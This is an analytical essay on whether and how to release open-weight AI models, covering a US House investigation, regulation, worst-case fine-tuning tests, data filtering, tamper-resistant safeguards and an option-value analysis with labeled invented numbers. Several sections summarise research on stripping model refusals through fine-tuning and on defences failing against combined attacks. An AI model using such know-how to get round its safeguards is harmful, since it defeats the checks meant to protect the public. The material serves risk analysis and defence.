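On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees began the investigation in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

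In their foreword to the full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley reports the chairs' warning that if Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

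People can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairs wrote that tracing these adapted versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right. A company that knows which model it uses might replace it in months, while a country that first has to find out which of its companies and their suppliers use one might need years.

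The comparison with Huawei exaggerates one difficulty, because replacing a model requires no physical work on towers. A company can often send its requests to a different model, though it then has to spend time testing whether everything still works. If DoorDash does this, it largely reverses its own decision to use the first model, but it doesn't affect anyone else's copy, and criminals would not join a replacement programme. The chairs' warning about removal is therefore mainly about dependence, which companies can undo at some expense.

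The investigation ended with 12 recommendations. One was an AI "bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Another was a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The list would be useful for models from any country, because a company can't replace a faulty model if it doesn't know that one of its suppliers has installed it.

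### Whom the law can still reach

Governments can't collect the copies, but they can regulate the businesses through which most people get access to a model. Some of these, such as Hugging Face, distribute weights, and others run models for paying customers. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to check who is using a model and for what. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but similarly argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

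A distribution site can delete a model that somebody has altered for criminal use, but it can't easily keep the model deleted. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model's use often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version, and that people turned away by one site can use another in a different country.

Commercial users are easier to regulate because they have addresses, auditors and money to lose. A government can forbid a bank to use a particular model and expect the bank to comply. In the European Union, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk can become the model's "provider", with the legal duties of one. That rule could bind a firm selling a modified model to hospitals, but it will do little about someone who strips out the safeguards and posts the result under a false name.

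Developers can also set conditions in their licences. The House chairs report that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which could give the developer some influence over those users later. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably grants permission to copy and modify the model, so it gave up the legal right to recall the model as well as the practical ability.

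The US government's powers over published weights are unsettled. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Lawfare reports that the debate has extended to liability for companies that host Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". The Constitution may also limit the government's powers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

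These powers work best against harms that need a business or a large audience. An app that makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs needs customers, a way to take payment and usually a place in an app store. Governments can put pressure on all of these without recovering any copies of the model. These powers help much less when a small group can do serious harm with one private copy.

### Testing the worst case first

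A developer that can't correct an open model after release has to learn more about its risks beforehand. The published version is a poor guide to those risks, because it may refuse dangerous requests that an altered version would answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how dangerous someone else could make gpt-oss in biology and hacking. The researchers, all at OpenAI, tested the model before the company released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

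They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests nearly to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then compared their most dangerous versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

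The altered gpt-oss fell short of o3 overall. In OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

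This was a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting refusals. It may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not also try to make the competing models as dangerous as possible. But it measured only what skilled people could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Fine-tuning methods and the tools people attach to the model will improve, so someone in 2028 may be able to do more with the same weights, and OpenAI will not be able to respond by changing them.

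Tse and colleagues say tests of this kind are necessary before an open release. They also want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, since a host can reduce some of the risk with monitoring and filters. A model that is too capable to release openly might therefore still be acceptable to host.

Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners evaluated it in controlled settings, other users then got access, and the company published the weights last. The House chairs report that in September an American developer tested the newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, as Z.AI is better known in China. The developer found that the model could build complete working cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.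 The chairs add that anyone could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

If a developer finds a dangerous ability during the early stages and publishes the weights anyway, everyone gets the ability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something, nobody can recover it by removing a safeguard; they have to teach it to the model. Developers can try to keep a model from learning about dangerous subjects by filtering documents on those subjects out of the data before training.

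In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards. They trained some models on all their data and others after removing documents about biology that could be used in weapons. The strictest filter discarded about 8 per cent of the main training data, much of it harmless. The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Even their more elaborate filter, in which a small AI model rechecked flagged documents, used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

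The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times as much further training as safeguards added after the original training had withstood.

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Discouragingly, gpt-oss did about as well at biology, although it should have done worse if halving the data had worked.

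The results can be reconciled, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, whereas OpenAI left about half of several datasets in place. A model that sees five hundred of the thousand documents containing a fact still has plenty of opportunity to learn it. Larger models may also need fewer examples, so a filter that works on a small model could fail on a frontier one. Casper and colleagues regard this as an open question. They suggest that filtering works better on a whole field of science than on either a narrow topic within it or a general tendency such as toxic language.

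O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. This probably matters more for frontier models, which can make better use of unfamiliar documents. Filtering will protect people best when the dangerous knowledge is both hard to find and hard to learn.

Hacking is hard to filter because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing the program. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a useful one, and the results from small biology models don't settle the question.

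### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Researchers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily remove their safeguards. Ideally, removing them would take about as much work as training a new model, but so far it takes very little. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers have consistently undone the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer. Some techniques aim to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but according to Tse and colleagues they tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

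Circuit-breaking did complement filtering. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject, which can help even when a user supplies information the model never learned. However, none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied information. Researchers are also trying to put dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model that the developer can withhold at release, but they have shown this to work only at a small scale.

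Casper and colleagues accept that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this burdensome. Safe makers have a similar aim, and some safes are rated by how many minutes they can withstand a burglar with tools. Half an hour can be enough if an alarm brings the police. But someone attacking a downloaded model can take months without setting off an alarm, and after one success everyone else can download the version with its safeguards removed. Tamper resistance may still deter casual misuse and delay the first dangerous version. A developer should not treat a safeguard as permanent because it survived a few weeks of testing.

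### Which mistakes fade with time?

Supporters of open release have two good replies. Publishing the weights lets far more people look for faults and repair them, and the danger from any one model may fade as better models and defences appear. How reassuring these replies are depends on the kind of harm.

Repair works well when the people using the model want it to be safe. If an open model writes insecure code or recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, outside researchers can examine the weights, find the problem and publish a corrected version, perhaps sooner than a single company would have. Tse and colleagues warn that this depends on somebody having the skill to act on the findings and on users adopting the fix. Where many products rely on the same faulty model, some will keep the fault for years, but most hospitals that hear of a dangerous dosing error will want to correct it.

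Releasing a repaired model doesn't stop people who want to cause harm, because they can keep using the old one. A safer image model doesn't help a child whose picture somebody has run through the old one. Newer image models don't make the old one less harmful either, because its images are already good enough to hurt people.

Time helps more against hacking. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, a model's ability to find that flaw is useless against them. Defenders can run open models on their own machines to find such flaws first, and as newer models find more of them, an old model should have fewer left to exploit. In a few years, an open model that alarms security experts today may be of little use against organisations that keep their software up to date, though many do not.

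Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that open access helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. Defenders also can't yet trust AI tools with their most important systems. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts tended to think that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

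The House chairs point to South Korea, where attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attackers used an open-source security-testing tool together with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed their account if they were using its hosted service. If they were running a downloaded copy, nobody could have withdrawn the model, and the banks had to rely on their own defences.

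Biological weapons are the hardest case for the view that a public model's danger fades with time. Suppose a public model could reliably guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its instructions would be just as dangerous ten years later, unless governments had made the materials harder to buy or prepared better vaccines and treatments. A newer public model might by then give even better instructions, and the old one would seem unimportant by comparison, but nobody would be any safer from it.

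## How much is waiting worth when a release cannot be undone?

A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights next year, but can't take them back once they are published. Two economics papers explain why this matters even to someone who cares only about average results. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, a problem much like the freeways Rittel and Webber had written about a year earlier. Both papers concluded that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in itself. This is called option value, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics, where "option value"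 also has another meaning.

Suppose planners are considering a road through a forest, and biologists will report in five years on whether the forest's plants are valuable. If the planners build now, the report will come too late to help them. Waiting lets them keep the forest if the plants are valuable and build the road if they aren't. An ordinary cost-benefit study misses this advantage because it compares the forest's average value with the road's value, as though the planners had to make the same choice whatever the biologists found. Henry showed that planners who use this method make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

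The value of waiting can be large. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might get a valuable crop from it. Fisher and Hanemann assumed only a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat would lead to such a crop. They estimated the expected future benefits at about $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so development was worth starting at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

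### The formula

The simplest version has two periods, now and later. Write 1 for going ahead irreversibly and 0 for holding back. *B*₁ is the benefit in the first period and *B*₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on an unknown fact, θ. E means the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In Fisher and Hanemann's version, the two choices are worth:

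Going ahead now: *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]

Holding back, learning θ and then choosing: *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

A decision-maker who ignores the coming information would value holding back at only *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}. The difference is the option value:

Option value = E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

The first term is what people get if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they get if they choose based on the averages. Option value can't be negative, because people who learn something can always do what they would have done anyway. It is zero if nothing they might learn would change their decision.

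Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the rule to investment, arguing that a firm should commit itself only when delay would cost more than the expected value of what the firm would learn by waiting. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction in an experiment where people who expected better information kept more of their choices open.

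The rule allows irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Its irreversibility reduces the expected benefits, which must then be weighed against the costs as usual. Rittel and Webber wrote that every irreversible trial "counts" but never said how much, and option value is one way to measure this.

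### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. A developer has a new model and two periods in which people could use it. Public weights yield a benefit of 15 per period, and hosting yields 10, because fewer people can adapt a hosted model to their needs. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model causes a one-time harm of *H* and cannot be undone. Hosting a dangerous model causes a harm of 50 per period. At the end of the first period, the developer finds out whether the model is dangerous.

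If the developer publishes now, it expects 15 in each of the two periods, minus 5 per cent of *H*, or 30 − 0.05*H*. If it withholds the model for one period and then publishes only if the model is safe, it expects 0.95 × 15, or 14.25. If it hosts the model in the first period, it gets 10 minus an expected loss of 2.5, then the same 14.25 from publishing only if the model is safe, for a total of 21.75. Publishing now therefore beats hosting first only if *H* is below 165, which is 11 times the benefit of public weights in one period.

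Suppose *H* is 200. Hosting first and then deciding gives 21.75, publishing immediately gives 20, and hosting for both periods regardless of what the developer learns gives 15. Comparing only the last two would wrongly lead the developer to publish immediately. The option value is 6.75, the difference between 21.75 and 15. Of this, 2 comes from being able to withdraw a dangerous model and 4.75 from being able to publish a safe one, so people who want open models also have a reason to value the delay.

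Hosting is also better than withholding here, because the benefit of 10 is larger than the expected loss of 2.5. Withholding would be better only if hosting a dangerous model for one period caused a loss of more than 200.

### When the test misses half the dangers

The developer in this example learns the truth after one period, which Rittel and Webber thought was impossible with a wicked problem. Suppose instead that the developer's test detects only half of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm, and that *H* is 1,000.

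| What the developer does | *H* = 200, test catches all | *H* = 1,000, test catches all | *H* = 1,000, test catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Withholds for one period, then publishes if the model passes | 14.25 | 14.25 | −10.4 |
| Hosts for one period, then publishes if the model passes | 21.75 | 21.75 | −2.9 |
| Hosts for both periods, unless the model fails | 17 | 17 | 16 |
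| Never releases the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the weaker test, a model that passes still has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, so publishing its weights carries an expected loss of about 26, for a benefit of 15. Every plan that ends in publishing the weights loses more than it gains. Never releasing the model would be better, and hosting it for both periods would be better still.

Rittel and Webber's doubt about tests matters most here. All of the option value comes from what the developer learns, so a developer that waits, runs a weak test and then publishes accepts the delay but removes only half of the danger. When *H* is 1,000, publishing a model that passed is better than continuing to host it only if the test catches at least about 90 per cent of dangerous models. Tests before release are weak at finding rare failures, so a developer would need good evidence to claim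 a rate that high.

A weak test is not always a reason for more caution, however. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, hosting first and then publishing is not the best plan at any value of *H*. The developer does best by publishing at once if *H* is below 280, because the test reveals too little to justify the delay, and by hosting for both periods if *H* is above 280. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that people gain nothing by delaying a decision if they can't resolve their ignorance in the meantime.

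### When people learn only by using the model

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. This suited their problem, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann accept that the assumption doesn't suit every problem. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off California to be worth extracting. If people can learn about a project only by starting it, the case for starting gets stronger. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the advantage of waiting can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

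How much this matters for a model depends on what kind of use would reveal the danger. If ordinary hosted use is enough, hosting serves the same purpose as the oil company's exploratory well, and the developer should host the model instead of withholding it. In the example with a perfect test and an *H* of 1,000, hosting first would still be worth 21.75, but a developer that withheld the model would learn nothing and would do better never to publish it.

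Hosting a model won't reveal a danger that appears only after strangers have the weights. The developer could publish the weights to find out, but by then it would be too late to do anything about that model. The lesson might still help with the next one, as OpenAI hoped when it published the smallest version of GPT-2 first.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models two ways of learning about a technology, scaling it up, which can't be reversed, and letting time pass, which delays the benefits. In the model, the company that decides how fast to scale is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period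 and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Staged release resembles such a limit, except that the developer usually sets its own cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also say that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They may be right, but a good outcome is weak evidence about whether the delay would have been worthwhile. Insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns down. Whether the pause was a good idea depended on what people knew in 2023 and what they could have learned by stopping.

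Hosting first has option value only if the developer might decide not to publish. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, cites a warning from Adner and Levinthal that a decision made in steps isn't automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to choose later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. A developer that will publish after two weeks whatever happens has no such decision to make. The limit on losses also fails if a thief steals the weights during hosting, because the loss could then be *H* instead of 50.

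Lessons learned by waiting can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer building ever stronger models should pause for safety research. An early pause protects more of the models that follow, but some of its findings may no longer apply to them. A later pause may teach more, because stronger models can help with the research, but it leaves the earlier models unprotected. A developer that delays a release to study a fault should therefore ask whether the findings will still apply to the model it eventually releases.

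### Where the numbers come from

The 5 per cent chance of danger in the example is made up, and a real developer would struggle to make a much better estimate. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) pointed out that researchers can estimate a health risk by counting how often people fall ill, but can't do this for global climate change, because it happens only once. A new frontier model poses the same difficulty, since nobody has a large sample of similar models and their consequences. With a perfect test and a 5 per cent chance of danger, publishing now beats hosting first if *H* is below 165. That limit would be 565 if the chance were 1 per cent and 115 if it were 10 per cent, and two careful people could easily disagree by that much.

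More elaborate models have the same problem. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four release policies and adds a penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. The paper varies thirteen inputs, including the harm from casual misuse, how quickly selected defenders put the model to use, and how quickly attackers and defenders could get a similar model elsewhere. Keeping the model hosted or restricted came out best in 7.7 per cent of cases when each input had a narrow range, and in 32.3 per cent when each had a wide range. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities and that the inputs are illustrative assumptions.

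Option value may also matter less than the ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but properly valuing the forests' worldwide benefits had a much larger effect. Similarly, a developer that has badly underestimated *H* should correct that first. The calculation is still useful for finding which number would change the decision. If hosting the model first is better at every plausible probability of danger, the developer doesn't need to work out whether that probability is 3 or 8 per cent.

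Even this calculation fails for the largest losses. Suppose *H* is a billion instead of 1,000, to stand for a catastrophe. Publishing for a benefit of 15 is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of danger is below 15 in a billion. Someone who guesses one in a million will refuse to publish, and someone who guesses one in a billion will go ahead. No test could show which guess is closer, so the calculation only restates the guess.

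The kind of loss also matters. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique and irreplaceable. Many people would refuse to risk the second kind for a small gain, even if the expected value were slightly positive. A developer facing such a loss needs a specific reason, not just a guess that the probability is low, to believe that the model can't cause it. Evidence that skilled people tried to make the model dangerous and failed would be one such reason.

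## Is withholding a model a safe default?

In the invented example, the developer could always get a result of exactly zero by never releasing its model. A real developer can't count on that, because people who would have used the model go without it, rivals may release something similar, and the model may do harm inside the company. The developer can easily change its mind and release the model later, but that may not undo the effects of withholding it. If criminals shut down a hospital that could have used the model to protect itself, a later release won't help the patients the hospital had to turn away.

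Wildavsky had this kind of loss in mind when he criticised "trial without error". How much people lose depends on what the developer withholds. The developer may host the model and withhold only the weights, limit access to a few selected users, or limit it to its own staff.

### What people lose, and who gains power

A hosted model gives most people most of what they want. Releasing the weights also lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and lets researchers study the model's internal workings. If a company withholds a frontier model's weights, people lose only what that model would have added to the open models they already have. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava plants offline by pointing a phone at a leaf. Their model is small enough to fit on the phone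 and hardly dangerous, and they would still have it if a company withheld a frontier model.

Withholding also leaves more power with the few companies that can train frontier models. They set the prices and decide who may use a model and for what. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces. The article's author works for Reflection, which has campaigned for open weights, and the figure probably leaves out models that businesses run on their own machines. Even so, customers with three main suppliers have little bargaining power.

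When Anthropic shut off Fable in June, every customer lost access within hours, whereas someone running a downloaded model would have kept theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute counts this among the benefits of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), because users can build on a model that its provider can't change or withdraw. Permanence is therefore one reason users value published weights, even though it also makes publishing them dangerous.

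Publishing a model's weights shares only some of the power. Anyone who can afford the hardware can then run and modify the model, but few companies can train the next one. If those companies stop publishing weights, everyone else is left with an increasingly outdated model.

### Marginal risk

To judge whether these losses are worth accepting, a developer needs to know how much danger withholding the model would avoid. This is the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a model adds very little risk by repeating instructions from a library book.

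The US government set out the idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency on whether to restrict open weights. It counts a risk as marginal only under three conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the model stayed closed.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable models.
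- Future open models would add to the risk from those already public, which nobody can withdraw.

In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep monitoring. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Developers have to repeat that comparison for every new model. NTIA also gave two warnings that people who cite marginal risk often leave out: the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another, and because most research uses models that are already public, researchers may not find evidence of a new danger until the model is public.

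In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues likewise say that an open model adds minimal risk if it offers only what is already cheap and easy to get. They report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. They want the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that equal them, and lighter checks for those well below them.

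That scale may be too lenient towards an open model that only matches the best closed ones. The Chinese model that an American developer tested in September could hack about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Only Anthropic's selected partners could use Mythos Preview, but criminals could download the Chinese model and run it without anyone monitoring them. The first open model to reach a dangerous level can therefore add a lot of risk, even if closed models reached it months earlier.

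### How long the head start lasts

Withholding a model's weights keeps an ability out of general circulation only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long that takes. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. Raschka notes that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

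The gap in hacking ability may be longer. In July the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump in ability in April. If the September test was accurate, an open model matched it in about five months. One run against the institute's simulated company network cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model that got about as far.

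A developer that withholds its weights can therefore expect to delay the spread of an ability by two to seven months. The institute describes the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

### Will others release it anyway?

In September, Fortune (2026) reported a warning that AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Developers can reason the same way about releases. If a rival will publish a similar model in three months, holding one back may seem pointless. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls the ability itself, or only who can use it easily.

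This reasoning leaves out the benefits. If people will soon be able to download a similar model, it will give them most of the same good as well as most of the same harm. Suppose that, without any rivals, a release would do 100 units of good and 150 of harm, spread evenly over a year. If a rival will publish an equivalent model after three months, releasing now adds only the first three months' effects, 25 units of good and 37.5 of harm. Both are a quarter of what they were, so the release is still a mistake. The rival changes the answer only if it reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added good.

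The rival can make releasing the model today look better or much worse, depending on what people do with the three months. Suppose they do nothing useful, and the model would do 150 of harm if released today and 140 if released in three months. Releasing it today then adds only 10 of harm for 25 of good, so the developer should go ahead. But if defenders use the time to fix the worst flaws in their systems, and the harm from a release in three months falls to 60, releasing today adds 90 of harm for the same 25 of good.

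When a rival releases its model also depends partly on the developer. A company can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model, but only if people outside the developer can use that model. Whether the rival publishes may also depend on what others do, as it did for several companies after OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2. If every developer releases because it expects the others to, their predictions can all be correct even though they could all have waited.

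One cautious company can't arrange that alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers have no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose allowing wider access to models that pass stricter safety assessments.

Comparing each release only with the one before also allows small risks to build up. Tse and colleagues cite a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose two developers take turns publishing models, and each model makes attackers 5 per cent more effective than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after 14 releases attackers are almost twice as effective as at the start. Benefits and defences build up too,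 so the total risk may still be worth accepting, but nobody has ever decided to accept it. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with what was public a year or two ago.

### Countries that depend on open models

The argument from rivals assumes that they will keep publishing their models, but the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and China may restrict what they release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public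 release. In October Beijing proposed export controls, which CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights.

If China does stop publishing its best models, American developers will find it much harder to claim that someone else will release a model similar to theirs anyway. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

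Withholding open-weight models would disrupt many governments' plans. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another 4 do so in part. These countries could keep using the copies they have, but they would have to train their own replacements, find another supplier or fall behind.

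American restrictions create a similar problem. After the government's order against Fable, Saif Khan, an expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open models would favour domestic companies with closed models and let other countries lead in open ones. These are good reasons for the United States to have capable open models, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable one, because a ministry that wants software in its own language can probably manage with a model that is six months old.

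### The open letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged the government not to restrict open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A version of the letter from later that month lists 273, most of them companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed a few days after the letter first appeared.

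The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default, because someone can steal them or they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a fault in any one affects many people. The signatories also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people find and fix faults when the weights are public.

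Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on them. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation. He accepted that the testing would have to include China to work.

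Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones, and Google and OpenAI signed even though they compete with Anthropic in selling closed models. Commercial interest is a reason to check each side's claims, but it doesn't show which claims are true.

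Amodei and the signatories both want testing, but they disagree about what should trigger a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This can work for a hosted model, but published weights can't be recalled once the harm has been demonstrated. Amodei's plan avoids this problem, but he did not say what test result should stop a release. Testers should assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards. The most capable open models might then fail every time, in which case the tests would amount to a ban on publishing them.

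### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while even the best defence would take years to put in place. If he is right, a few months' head start would do little against this danger, and a single developer can't provide much more than that. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking.

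In hacking, much depends on who gets the model first. A software maker that finds a flaw still has to write a fix and persuade customers to install it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at once. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker may well move faster, but with a three-month head start the software maker may get rid of the flaw before the attacker starts looking. Defenders' need for strong models is therefore a good argument for giving them early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, but a weaker one for publishing the weights.

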